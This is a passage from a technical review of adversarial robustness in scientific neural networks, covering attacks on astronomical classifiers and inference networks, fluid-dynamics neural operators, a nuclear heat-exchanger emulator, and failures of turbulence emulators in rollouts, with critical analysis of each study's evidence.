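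Ćiprijanović and colleagues then trained the network with domain adaptation, which penalises differences between the network's internal representations of low-noise and high-noise images. Accuracy rose from 43% to 66% on high-noise images and from 72% to 82% on low-noise images. The one-pixel attack still succeeded on 136 of the 150 images (91%), but it took more search steps, and the altered images had to move about 2.3 times as far in the network's internal representation before they crossed into the wrong class. Distances inside two separately trained networks are not measured on a common scale, so the factor of 2.3 may partly reflect a difference in scale.

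Finding the worst pixel by search also does not mean that a random cosmic ray would change an image's class. The images are 100 pixels on a side, so if only one pixel could change the class, a random hit would land on it one time in 10,000. Misclassifying 0.01% of the galaxies whose images are hit would hardly matter to most studies.

Adversarial attacks can also mislead networks that estimate numbers from images. *Adversarial training applied to Convolutional Neural Network for photometric redshift predictions* (2020) studies an inference network that estimates a galaxy's redshift, and hence its distance, from images. Tiny perturbations to the images made its predictions fail dramatically, and images altered to mislead one network also affected a network of another design. Retraining on altered images helped but did not fully solve the problem.

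A sceptic might reply that these perturbations are too contrived to matter. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, answer this by including the measurement uncertainty in the attack. Their method looks for an altered event x that minimises

(1/N) Σ ((xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ)/σᵢ)² + p²

where x⁰ is the recorded event, N is the number of values in it, σᵢ is the uncertainty of each value, and p is the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, in its original answer. If the classifier is nearly certain, leaving the event alone costs about 1. The search will therefore alter the event only if it can lower the confidence with changes that, on average, stay within the uncertainty. Ordinary measurement noise would itself contribute about 1 to the left-hand term, so an attack that succeeds is no larger than noise, though it is much better aimed.

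IceCube is a detector made of 5,160 light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. In 2024, the IceCube team reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with an expected background of half an event. Classifiers had selected these candidates from images of the light signals. Flek and colleagues attacked the classifier that separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, assuming an uncertainty of 10% in each pixel. One of the seven events changed class. The other six changed only when the assumed uncertainty was about ten times larger, a level that the detector's known performance rules out.

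In simulated data, electron neutrinos that the classifier had mistaken for tau neutrinos usually changed class under perturbations no larger than the normal uncertainty, while real tau neutrinos needed much larger ones. The one fragile candidate may therefore be background, which would be unsurprising because an expected background of 0.5 events gives about a 39% chance of at least one. The result supports the other six candidates being tau neutrinos, provided the uncertainty model is right. That model treats errors in different pixels as independent, so a calibration error that affected many pixels together would need a separate test.

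### Running the simulator on the inferred parameters

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, used a simulator to check the network's answer after the attack, which none of the attacks described so far did. They studied inference networks that learn from simulated examples to turn any observation directly into a posterior. The method is called amortized because the computationally intensive simulations are run once, before training, and every later inference takes very little computation. Astronomers use the same method, but these tests used simulators of infectious disease, predators and prey, and the electrical activity of neurons.

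The attack searches for a small change to the observation that maximises the divergence between the old and new posteriors. As with emulators, a change in the output does not by itself prove an error, so Gloeckler and colleagues drew parameters from the new posterior, ran the simulator with them, and found that its output did not match the altered observation. In one case, the original recording of a neuron had a single spike and the altered one looked almost identical, but the parameters inferred from the altered recording produced two spikes. For some of the problems, they also computed the correct posterior by slow sampling and confirmed that the network's estimate was poor.

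A mismatch could also arise because the simulator can't produce the altered observation with any parameters. Gloeckler and colleagues found signs of this in an epidemic model, where the attack added a late rise in infections that the model does not allow. But the attacks differed greatly between networks, even for the same simulator. If impossible data were the main cause, the same changes should have harmed all the networks. The researchers concluded that the attacks mostly exploited weaknesses specific to each network. In all but the simplest of the six test problems, adversarial perturbations changed the posterior several orders of magnitude more than random ones of the same size, as measured by the divergence.

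Their defence penalises a network during training for changing its posterior too quickly as the data change. For a small perturbation d, the divergence is approximately

½ dᵀ I d

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the posterior is to each combination of data values. The worst direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is expensive to compute, so they penalise the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is never smaller. This makes the network less sensitive in every direction, including those in which it ought to respond.

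The defence made the attacks much less effective, but training took about four times as long and the posteriors tended to be too wide. Overly wide error bars are usually safer than overly narrow ones, but they waste information. Two common ways to make a network more reliable, averaging several networks and adding random noise to the training data, barely helped. The defence also worked on a simulator of nerve cells in a crab's stomach, with 31 parameters and 2,400 numbers in each observation.

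Every answer a network gives about a gravitational wave can be checked. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) use an inference network to propose parameters for a pair of merging black holes. For each proposal, they compute the gravitational wave those parameters would produce and how probable the data would be if the proposal were correct. They then weight the proposal by multiplying this probability by the prior probability of the parameters and dividing by the probability the network gave them. If the network's posterior is right, all the weights are nearly equal. When they corrupted data to mislead the network, the check detected the attack, because a few proposals carried almost all the weight and 10,000 proposals were worth only about one draw from the correct posterior.

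The check requires a physical calculation for each proposal. Dax and colleagues usually get results within an hour with a faster model of the waves and within ten hours with a slower one. With a slow simulator, the check would be impractical. An emulator could speed it up, but the check would then contain the emulator's own errors. Others have tried to make the network more robust. *Adaptive Epsilon Adversarial Training for Robust Gravitational Wave Parameter Estimation* (2024) trains an inference network on perturbed signals and adapts the size of the perturbation to the signal.

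### Has anyone attacked an astronomical emulator?

The table lists the attacks by what each network does.

| Study | Network attacked | Input | Output | Comparison used to judge the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Melchior | Inference network | Map of dark matter | Two cosmological parameters | Result for the unaltered map |
| Huang and colleagues | Two discriminative models and one generative model | Stellar spectrum | Properties of the star | Random perturbations |
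| Ćiprijanović and colleagues | Classifier | Galaxy image | Type of galaxy | Original class |
| Flek and colleagues | Classifier | Neutrino event | Type of neutrino | Measurement uncertainty |
| Gloeckler and colleagues | Inference network | Simulated observation | Posterior | Simulator run with the inferred parameters |
| Dax and colleagues | Inference network | Gravitational-wave data | Posterior | Exact probability of the data |

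None of these attacks perturbs an emulator's input. The attack on The Cannon comes closest, because The Cannon contains a model that predicts a spectrum from labels. But that model learned from observed stars rather than a simulator, and Huang and colleagues perturbed the observed spectrum rather than the model's input labels. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, still cite Horowitz and Melchior's attack as evidence that emulators do not do exactly what simulations do.

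Part of the argument carries over to field-level emulators, which are also differentiable networks with many inputs, so small errors in their slopes can add up in the same way. Horowitz and Melchior showed that this can happen in a network trained on cosmic structure, even when the standard summary of the map hardly changes. Their result makes it more plausible that an emulator of cosmic structure has similar weaknesses, but it isn't evidence of how large they are.

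Inference networks are also likely to be more vulnerable than emulators. Suppose that changing a parameter by 1% changes a map by only 0.1%. A perfect emulator shrinks the change by a factor of ten, so a perfect inference network has to magnify it by the same factor to recover the parameter. The output of an inference network therefore often has to change steeply with its input, and an attacker can exploit steep slopes that point in slightly wrong directions.

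The perturbation also comes from a different source. A miscalibrated telescope alters the data that an inference network receives, but a sampling program or a researcher chooses an emulator's input. The calibration error enters later, when the program compares the emulator's output with the data. A wrong slope in the emulator can then make the fit respond to an error that it should ignore. In the earlier example of fitting one label, suppose that the emulator's slope is g + e instead of g, where e is at right angles to g and a tenth as long. A perturbation of the data along e should have no effect on the fitted label, but it moves the label about a tenth as far as a real signal of the same size would. As with the false peaks in stellar mass, the emulator's average error would not reveal this weakness.

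Astronomers now rely on emulators for fits of this kind on a large scale. *Stellar parameters and abundances for 3.2 million DESI DR1 spectra* (2026) uses a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each to predict a star's spectrum from its labels. The paper compares the fitted labels with those from two other surveys, APOGEE and GALAH. This comparison is a useful test of the whole procedure on real stars, but it doesn't include a search for inputs where the network predicts poorly.

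As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an attack on a forward astronomical emulator and rerun the simulator at the perturbed input, whether in cosmology, stellar spectroscopy or astrochemistry. Recent papers test emulators in other ways. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) compares four families of emulators for the chemistry of interstellar gas by their accuracy, their estimates of their own uncertainty, and how their errors grow when they run repeatedly on their own output. *The Fast & Fourier* (2026), on an emulator for the light of planet-forming discs, reports errors on held-out spectra. Most of the worst cases are either unusual discs at the edges of the parameter ranges or very opaque discs for which the simulations themselves are noisy. An attack could lead to the opaque discs, and researchers could mistake the simulation noise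 for a failure of the emulator.

*Bayesian Inference of Initial Conditions from Non-Linear Cosmic Structures using Field-Level Emulators* (2023) is the closest work to an attack, though its search has a different goal. It starts from a map of dark matter and infers the initial conditions that produced it. A sampler uses the gradients of a field-level emulator to adjust an enormous number of input values until the emulator's output matches the map. A full simulation run from the inferred initial conditions accurately reproduced the masses and density profiles of haloes. If the inputs had matched the map only because of errors in the emulator, the full simulation should have exposed the errors.

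This is better evidence than a held-out test, because the search could have drifted towards inputs where the emulator is inaccurate. But the sampler was designed to find a good match to the data and kept to statistically plausible initial conditions. An attacker would look for the largest error, and might find one at initial conditions the sampler would never come near.

The computing time that simulations require probably doesn't explain why nobody has published such an attack. At the processor time per particle that Scoggins and colleagues reported, a simulation with the 512³ particles that the N-body emulator was built for would take about 330 processor-hours, and an attacker would need only one simulation for each perturbation worth checking.

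## Attacks on learned simulators of fluids and other physical systems

Outside astronomy, researchers have attacked forward emulators directly. Most of these emulators replace a solver, a program that calculates how a fluid moves. A solver for a small two-dimensional flow runs quickly, so an attacker can compute S(x+d) at the perturbed input and measure the emulator's error. Some researchers have done this, while others have measured only how much the emulator's output changed.

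### Fourier neural operators

Adesoji and Chen presented their 2022 paper as the first study of adversarial robustness in networks built for scientific discovery. They attacked the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which other researchers had introduced in 2020 as a fast replacement for solvers of partial differential equations. Each layer of an FNO splits the input field into waves, multiplies the amplitudes of the longest waves by learned numbers, drops the shorter waves and adds the rest back together. The layer also transforms the values at each grid point separately, which preserves some fine detail. Because every wave extends across the whole grid, a change at one point can affect the prediction everywhere.

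Adesoji and Chen used three standard problems. For the Burgers equation, the FNO takes the velocity of a fluid along a line and predicts the velocity some time later. For Darcy flow, it takes a map of how easily fluid passes through rock and predicts the pressure. For the Navier–Stokes equations, it takes a swirling two-dimensional flow and predicts its later state. The error grew quickly as the perturbations got larger, especially for Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes. Adesoji and Chen ran the solver on the perturbed input only for Navier–Stokes. The results for the other two problems are weaker because they depend on borrowed reference solutions.

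The perturbations had to stay within a limit at each grid point but did not have to look like natural flows. The Navier–Stokes benchmark describes a flow by its vorticity, the rate at which the fluid spins at each point, and almost any pattern of spin belongs to some possible flow. However, an attack that changes every grid point by the maximum allowed can raise the vorticity at one point and lower it at the next, and viscosity would quickly smooth out such a pattern in a real fluid. The perturbed inputs are therefore possible but may be very unlikely.

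Sun attacked FNOs on the same three problems and ran the solver at every step of the search. For one Navier–Stokes input, the attack raised the loss, which measures the disagreement between network and solver, from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. Sun uses "loss" both for the size of the error and for half its square. If these figures are half the squared error, the error itself grew by a factor of about 2.8. This is a single example chosen for display, so it shows that such failures exist but not how large they typically are.

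Across Sun's experiments, the loss increased roughly as a power of the perturbation's size, which suggests that even very small perturbations have some effect. Attacks that used more information from the solver were generally stronger, so an attacker who searches with only the network may miss the inputs where the emulator's error is largest.

Sun also derives which small perturbation does the most damage. Let e = f(x) − S(x) be the error that already exists at x, and let J be the matrix of its slopes, which are the emulator's slopes minus the simulator's. For a small perturbation d, the squared error changes by

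½‖e + Jd‖² − ½‖e‖² ≈ d · (Jᵀe)

The worst perturbation of length ε points along Jᵀe and adds about ε‖Jᵀe‖ to the existing error. Suppose the emulator is off by 0.02 and a perturbation introduces an error of 0.01. The total error is 0.03 if the two errors point the same way, but only about 0.022 if they are at right angles.

Steep slopes in an emulator do no harm if the simulator has the same ones, because J is then zero. Some researchers still measure robustness by the emulator's slopes alone.

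### Other flows and other sciences

Chen, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics*, tested FNOs and U-Nets on three two-dimensional flows. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks a field to capture its large features, then expands it to restore the detail. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found both kinds of emulator to be adversarially fragile. This makes it less likely that the fragility is peculiar to FNOs, which process the field as waves. But Dai and colleagues give no perturbation sizes or error growth, so their account doesn't show how serious the failures are.

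Chen, Cao and Zhang also conclude that conventional adversarial training is impractical for such emulators, because it creates new perturbed inputs throughout training and each one would need its own simulation.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, extended the question to five fields: climate modelling, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics and wireless communication. Two of the paper's seventeen authors appear to be Chen and Zhang of the fluid study, so the two papers are not fully independent. The five fields are not equally relevant to emulators. A network that predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms replaces a slow quantum calculation, so it is an emulator in the sense used here. A network that manages a radio link does not replace a simulator, so its failures are bad decisions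 rather than departures from S.

The paper argues that scientists cannot use robustness tests from image recognition unchanged, because scientific networks have to respect physical constraints and remain numerically stable. For a molecule, a sensible test would compare the forces the network predicts with those from a new quantum calculation at the perturbed atomic positions.

### A heat exchanger with 102 inputs

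Roy and colleagues attacked emulators meant for the digital twin of a nuclear plant, a model that runs alongside the real plant and takes in its sensor readings. They emulated a type of heat exchanger designed for advanced reactors, in which fluid flows through a rectangular channel with a heated wall. They assumed an intruder could falsify the readings before they reached the emulator, and they used only simulated data.

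They ran 1,546 simulations with Fluent, a commercial fluid-dynamics program, and held out 310 for testing. Each simulation took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor. The 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet and the heat flux (the heat entering per unit area) at 100 positions along the wall. The outputs are the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points.

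They trained four kinds of network. Three are related to DeepONet, a neural operator that uses separate parts to encode the inputs and the location where the user wants a prediction, then combines the two codes. S-DeepONet reads the heat-flux values one after another. POD-DeepONet builds each output field by mixing 32 fixed patterns from the training simulations. NOMAD multiplies the two codes together and passes the result through a further network. The fourth, MIMONet, joins all the codes into one list. All four had test errors between 1.3% and 1.5%.

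The table shows how often the search changed a network's prediction by more than 30%, depending on how many inputs it could alter.

| Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

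In their abstract, Roy and colleagues say that changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The detailed results don't support the upper end of that range. Fewer than 1% of 102 inputs means one input, and no attack on a single input moved any network's output by more than 40%. S-DeepONet passed 40% only when the search could alter at least three inputs, and NOMAD only when it could alter at least five. The abstract also mixes two measures. The 1.5% is the difference between emulator and simulator, while the 37% to 63% is the difference between two outputs of the same emulator.

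Four networks with almost the same test error responded very differently to attack. To explain this, Roy and colleagues computed the slope sᵢ for each input, meaning how much the whole output field changes per unit change in input i. They then estimated how many inputs matter:

effective number = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²)

This measure equals 1 if the output depends on a single input and 102 if it depends equally on all of them. It was about 1 for POD-DeepONet, 4 for S-DeepONet, and 31 to 32 for the other two. They argue that a network is easiest to attack by changing a few inputs if its sensitivity is both large and concentrated in a few inputs.

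The reported figures allow a rough check of this. Dividing the sum of the slopes by the effective number gives a typical slope for the inputs that matter, about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.019 for S-DeepONet and 0.007 for MIMONet and NOMAD. This matches the order of the success rates for one altered input. If the effects of altering three inputs simply add up, attacks should succeed more often on S-DeepONet than on POD-DeepONet, and they do. The explanation fits less well for ten inputs, because MIMONet and NOMAD have nearly the same slopes but the search succeeded on 36.1% of cases for one and 62.3% for the other.

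The networks' designs suggest further reasons. POD-DeepONet can produce only mixtures of its 32 patterns, which limits how strange its output can become. S-DeepONet summarises the whole heat profile in its state after the last value, so the values near the end have the most influence. The search concentrated on those positions, and how often it chose each one correlated closely with the slopes (0.99).

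### Which changes were errors?

Roy and colleagues did not rerun Fluent at the perturbed inputs, but other details of their study suggest which changes were errors.

For MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, every successful attack on a single input changed the inlet speed or the inlet temperature. In the simulations, the speed varies between 4 and 5 metres per second and the temperature varies independently between 263 and 323 kelvin. The attack had to stay within a narrower range, so a case with an altered inlet speed looks just like an ordinary held-out case, and the networks were accurate to about 1.5% on those. The simplest explanation for most of these successes is that the prediction changed because the flow would have changed too. An intruder who falsified the inlet speed would also get a prediction for the wrong speed from Fluent, so this is a problem with the plant's security rather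 than a failure of the emulator.

Some of the changes were probably errors, however. If all four networks were reproducing the physics, an attack that worked on one should usually work on the others, but attacks on a single input carried over to another network in only 2% to 36% of cases. The 30% cut-off exaggerates the disagreement, because a change of 31% in one network and 29% in another counts as a failure to carry over, but this is unlikely to account fully for such low rates. Another hundred runs of Fluent, about 6% of the number already done, would have done much to settle whether the changes were errors.

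Attacks on the heat profile are more likely to have exposed real errors. POD-DeepONet's slopes for all 100 heat-flux values were around 10⁻¹², so those values had almost no effect on its output. Yet it was about as accurate as the other networks on held-out simulations in which the maximum heat flux ranged from 8 to 20 kilowatts per square metre. The true pressure and velocity must therefore hardly depend on the heat flux. When the search could alter three or more inputs, 40% to 51% of successful attacks on S-DeepONet changed only the heat profile. A correct emulator's output should barely have changed, but S-DeepONet's changed by more than 30%.

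However, these altered profiles do not resemble anything in the training data. Roy and colleagues describe every heat profile as half of a sine wave, near zero at both ends of the wall and highest in the middle, with only the height varying. The training inputs therefore vary in just three ways (inlet speed, inlet temperature and height of the heat profile), although the network receives 102 numbers. As with the transverse waves in the N-body emulator, training does not constrain how the network responds to changes in the other 99 directions.

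The permitted range makes this worse. An altered heat-flux value must lie within one standard deviation of the average for the whole profile, between 6.3 and 18.9 kilowatts per square metre. At the end of the wall, where the value should be close to zero, even the smallest permitted change produces an abrupt spike. If the training profiles are half sine waves with different heights, any weighted average of them is also a half sine wave, without a spike. The altered inputs would then lie outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all such averages, although Roy and colleagues argue that they stay within it. The real profiles may differ somewhat from the description, because the average heat flux they report is higher than the half-sine formula would give.

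A plant operator could probably detect the spikes by comparing each reading with its neighbours, and could often detect the attack from the outputs too. Roy and colleagues checked whether the attacked predictions stayed within three standard deviations of normal ones. All the successful attacks on one input did, but at most 28% of those on three or more inputs did. So when an attack is hardest to notice, the model is most likely to be predicting correctly from false readings, while the clearest errors come from inputs that a simple check might reject.

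Roy and colleagues also prove that an accurate emulator must inherit the sensitivity of the system it imitates, and they conclude that accuracy inherently makes an emulator vulnerable. This conclusion follows only if vulnerability means that perturbing the input changes the emulator's output, rather than that it makes the output differ from the simulator's.

### Random noise and chosen noise

Some tests of perturbed inputs find no serious problem. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) trained 750 emulators, 50 for each combination of three architectures (FNO, DeepONet and the convolutional neural operator, or CNO) and five equations, and ran the same set of stress tests on all of them. The equations describe quantum waves, electrostatic fields, fluids, the prices of financial options and a chaotic system.

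One of the tests adds small perturbations to the input. Others change the physical parameters, the boundary conditions or the grid resolution, or run the emulator for longer than in training. Shikhman reports each result as a degradation factor:

D = worst error in the stress test / error on ordinary test data

Perturbations had only a mild effect on all three architectures for the Navier–Stokes equations, but they were one of the main causes of failure for the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges. On the Poisson equation, the FNO had the lowest error on ordinary data but was the least robust to perturbations, while the CNO had the highest error on ordinary data but stayed stable when perturbed. As in the heat-exchanger study, accuracy on held-out data did not predict how a network would respond to perturbed inputs.

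The degradation factor can make an accurate network look worse than a less accurate one. Suppose a perturbation raises one network's error from 0.1% to 1% and another's from 5% to 10%. The factors are 10 and 2, but the first network's error is still only a tenth of the second's. Shikhman also reports the absolute errors on ordinary data, which help in interpreting the factors.

The measured error here also depends on the choice of reference solution. Shikhman describes the perturbed inputs as corrupted, and a user with a corrupted input may well want the solution for the clean one. If the test uses that solution as its reference, part of the measured error is the change in the true solution caused by the perturbation. For fine-grained noise in the charges of a Poisson problem, this part should be small, because halving the wavelength of a disturbance reduces its effect on the potential to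 a quarter. Most of the FNO's extra error would then come from the network itself.

Shikhman's perturbations differed from those in the attacks by Adesoji and Chen and by Sun, which may explain the mild result for Navier–Stokes. Shikhman used the same fixed set for every architecture, so the perturbations were not tailored to the weaknesses of a particular network. The advantage of a chosen perturbation over a random one grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For small perturbations on Shikhman's Navier–Stokes grid of 64 × 64 points, a typical random one has about one sixty-fourth of the effect of the worst one.

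Repeating the random test doesn't help much, because the worst of 1,000 random perturbations would still have only about 5% of the effect of the chosen one. Training 50 networks gives a more reliable average over networks, but it doesn't make the search for inputs that harm any one of them more thorough.

FNOs also resist random noise because the Fourier part of each layer drops short wavelengths. Shikhman's two-dimensional versions keep only the 12 longest wavelengths in each direction. Random noise spreads evenly over all wavelengths, so the Fourier part drops most of it. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the wavelengths that the network keeps.

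Random tests can still reveal a fragile emulator, as they did for the Poisson equation. They are the right test when an emulator's inputs contain ordinary measurement noise and nobody is tampering with them, because the user then needs to know how the emulator responds to typical noise.

In that respect, an emulator can even outperform conventional methods. *Uncertainty quantification and stability of neural operators for prediction of three-dimensional turbulence* (2025) compared FNO-based emulators with the dynamic Smagorinsky model, a standard method that simulates large eddies and approximates the effect of small ones. The test added perturbations at six strengths to all the Fourier waves of a turbulent flow. The standard method failed at the two highest strengths, while the FNO-based emulators with added constraints remained stable. But stable predictions can still differ from the true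 flow, and the errors in how energy was spread across scales generally grew with the perturbation.

Roy and colleagues also tested random changes, with 50 trials per test case and the same limits as in the attack. These changes moved the output by more than 30% in at most 8.7% of cases. For S-DeepONet with three altered inputs, random changes succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the attack. Roy and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the attacks exploit weaknesses in the networks rather than an ordinary sensitivity to inputs.

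A large gap between the effects of random and searched perturbations doesn't prove that the network is flawed, because a perfect emulator could show one too. Suppose that a real heat exchanger depends mainly on the inlet speed and temperature. A random choice of one input out of 102 would pick one of these about one time in fifty, whereas a search would find them almost every time. To prove a weakness in the network, researchers have to compare its response with the solver's for the same perturbation. Dai and colleagues did this in their study of three-dimensional turbulence. Their emulator magnified its worst perturbation 2.86 times in one step, while the solver magnified none that they tried by more than about 1.04 times.

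A failed attack is also weak evidence that a network is safe. Roy and colleagues repeated their attacks using projected gradient descent instead of differential evolution. On S-DeepONet with three or more altered inputs, gradient descent succeeded in only 6% to 44% of cases, while differential evolution succeeded in at least 94%. On NOMAD with ten altered inputs, gradient descent succeeded more often, in 82% of cases compared with 66%. Testing with only one of the two methods would have made one of these networks look safer than it is.

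### How small is a small perturbation?

Perturbations to an emulator that takes sensor readings can be judged against the sensor's error. In the heat-exchanger study, one standard deviation is 17 kelvin for the inlet temperature and 0.26 metres per second, or about 6%, for the inlet speed. An ordinary industrial thermocouple is accurate to about 2 kelvin. If a 17-kelvin shift changes the output by 30% and the response is roughly proportional, a 2-kelvin shift would change it by about 4%. The study is relevant to deliberate tampering, where an intruder can choose any value that escapes notice, but it gives little reason to worry about normal sensor noise.

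Many emulators get their inputs from a sampling program or a researcher rather than from measurements, so it is useful to ask whether either would ever choose the perturbed input. They probably wouldn't choose a grid-scale pattern found by a gradient search, but smooth perturbations are more plausible. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues attacked an emulator of the Burgers equation with smooth bumps about 20 grid points wide on a grid of 64, and used the harmful inputs as extra training cases. Those bumps could easily appear in a real initial condition, but they are far too large to count as noise.

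For an emulator that steps a flow forward in time, the size of an attack can also be compared with the emulator's own error. Dai and colleagues limited their attacks to 5% of the norm of the flow field because their basic emulator makes an error of about that size in a single step. In a rollout, that error becomes part of the next input, so the emulator has to handle perturbations about as large as the attacker's at every step, although these are not chosen to target the directions in which it is most sensitive.

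## Failures that arise without an attacker

Nobody has much reason to sabotage an emulator of, say, the early universe, so for most scientific work the attacks described so far matter only if ordinary use can produce similarly bad inputs. Horowitz and Melchior adjusted even their more realistic systematic effect until the network failed, so evidence about ordinary use has to come from elsewhere.

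The two obvious places to look for failures without an attacker are the rollout and the use of an emulator to search for the best design or the best fit to data. Such a search favours inputs where the emulator's errors happen to make the result look good.

### Running an emulator on its own output

Dai and colleagues studied rollouts of three-dimensional turbulence on a grid of 128³ points. In their solver, a random force stirs the fluid at large scales, eddies pass the energy down to smaller scales, and viscosity removes it at the smallest. Once the energy going in balances the energy lost, the flow stays within one family of states, called its attractor. The training data came from eleven simulations that had already reached the attractor, so the data included no states outside it. The basic emulator, a U-Net with 28 million weights, takes the velocity and pressure at one moment and predicts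 them a twentieth of a turnover time later.

The emulator's 5% error put the next input slightly off the attractor, where the network had no training. Some rollouts then blew up, reaching far more energy than the simulated flow ever had. Others froze, and each prediction was almost identical to the last, although the energy still looked normal. In others the flow kept moving with a plausible energy, but its small-scale structure drifted away from that of real turbulence.

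Dai and colleagues counted a rollout as failed once its energy had risen or fallen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), or once its flow had changed by less than 3% per step for three steps in a row, compared with 10 to 25% per step in the simulation. By this standard, the basic U-Net lasted a median of 21 steps, about one turnover time. In one rollout, the energy was 1% above its starting value at step 5 but 33 times that value by step 20.

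### Why chaos is not the cause

Turbulence is chaotic, so small errors grow in the solver too, but they grow too slowly to explain these failures. A small difference between two simulations takes about 23 steps to grow by a factor of e. If each step of a rollout added a new 5% error, all these errors pointed in the same direction, and chaos amplified them at this rate, the total error at step 15 would be about 100% of the flow. If the errors pointed in unrelated directions, it would be closer to 30%. The U-Net's median error at step 15 was 350%.

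Dai and colleagues also measured the growth directly. For both the solver and the network, they changed a state by 0.1% of its length in a chosen direction, advanced the changed and unchanged states by one step, and compared the results. The table gives the factor by which one step multiplied the change.

| Direction of the change | Solver | Basic U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
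| The U-Net's own one-step error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Random | 0.417 | 1.04 |

The network's factors do not match the solver's, as they would if it had learned the real dynamics, including the chaos. If 1.036 is the solver's true maximum, a disturbance in the network's worst direction must change the emulator's error by at least 1.8 times the disturbance's size.

The worst directions for the network and the solver are also nearly unrelated. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles, never exceeded 0.004. This is weak evidence on its own, and the growth factors are more informative, because almost any two directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly at right angles, even those of two physical disturbances in different corners of the box.

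The team searched for the solver's worst direction with fourteen rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly runs the solver and uses the resulting difference as the next disturbance. This search is good at finding disturbances that keep growing, but it can miss one that grows quickly for a single step and then fades. However, the team reports applying the same probes to the network, so the comparison is fair, and the argument from the speed of chaos doesn't depend on the search.

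Two other explanations also failed. The network isn't given the random force that stirs the fluid, but a different force changes the next state by less than 1%, far less than the network's 5% error. The network's output also slightly violates incompressibility, but correcting this at every step of one rollout delayed its failure only from step 13 to step 14.

A rollout resembles power iteration, which may be why it reaches bad inputs without an attacker. Each call acts on the error left by the previous one, so the part of the error in a fast-growing direction gradually comes to dominate. Suppose a hundredth of the initial 5% error lies in the network's worst direction. If that part grew by 2.86 times at every step, it would be about 190 times larger after five steps and would amount to nearly 10% of the flow, twice the whole error at the start. Error grows more slowly in real rollouts, presumably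 because the flow keeps changing and the worst direction changes with it. The U-Net's error grew by roughly 35% per step over the first 15 steps.

### Repairing the network as a test

If the network fails because it was never trained on states off the attractor, then training it on the correct next steps from such states should help. Dai and colleagues collected 242 of these states. Of these, 132 came from the first 32 steps of rollouts by an earlier version of the network, and 66 came from gradient attacks on the network. The team made the other 44 by perturbing training states in directions that the solver either amplifies or strongly damps. They ran the solver for four steps from each state and mixed the results into the data for further training.

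The median time to failure rose from 21 steps to 721, or about 36 turnover times. Five training runs with different random seeds gave values between 705 and 784 steps. None of the other training methods compared got past 110 steps. The growth factor in the network's worst direction fell from 2.86 to 1.01, although the training objective did not include this factor.

More data and more training do not explain the improvement. Dai and colleagues gave another copy of the network a similar number of new frames from ordinary simulations (984, compared with 968) and trained it on the same schedule. This copy lasted 47 steps. The two sets of new frames differed mainly in where they came from, so the repair is strong evidence for the diagnosis.

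The rollout states mattered most. A network trained without them lasted only 54 steps, while one trained without the attacked states lasted 396. But rollout states alone were not enough. A network trained only on them kept its energy in the normal range for 674 steps, but it had frozen by step 86. A rollout visits only the bad states that the current network reaches, and the retrained network can reach others. The exact size of each contribution is uncertain, because some of these comparisons began from different partly trained networks and most were single runs.

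The repaired network still gets the small scales wrong. Over the last third of the first 200 steps, its enstrophy, which measures the total amount of spin in the flow, was 7.4 times too high. The original network's was 932 times too high, but the repaired network is still too inaccurate for any study of small eddies. One step of the solver removes more than half of a random disturbance, while a step of the repaired network leaves it at full strength. A rollout can therefore avoid failure by the team's standard and still be a poor simulation.

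### Accurate for one step, but not for twenty

On ordinary validation data, the repaired network had the largest one-step error of all the U-Nets in the main comparison. Its mean squared error was 1.7 times that of the original, yet it lasted 34 times as long. Choosing between the two by their one-step error on held-out data would have meant picking the network that failed sooner. Similarly, of two networks with other designs, the one with a one-step error of 12% failed after 6 steps, while the one with an error of 16% lasted 11.

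The growth factor in the worst direction was a better guide. Across seven U-Nets with different training, the rank correlation between this factor and the time until the energy left its normal range was −0.93. Seven networks are too few to establish a law, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the seven failed between steps 13 and 29, and retraining the basic network with another seed can move its failure from step 13 to step 22, so the order of those four means little. But the two networks with factors close to 1 far outlasted the five with factors above 2.

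The results also come from a single type of flow, turbulence in a periodic box with no walls and no preferred direction. Its Reynolds number, which rises as viscosity matters less and the flow becomes more turbulent, is low because the grid could not resolve stronger turbulence. In a second, more viscous version of the same flow, the repair raised the time to failure from 77 steps to 540. It helped a Fourier neural operator much less, delaying the point at which that network froze from step 17 to step 35.

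Rollouts are a concern only for some emulators. The N-body emulator goes from the initial conditions to the final state in one call, so its errors never become its input. Emulators of interstellar chemistry that run on their own output can compound their errors, so testing them on a single step is not enough.

### Searching for a better laser pulse

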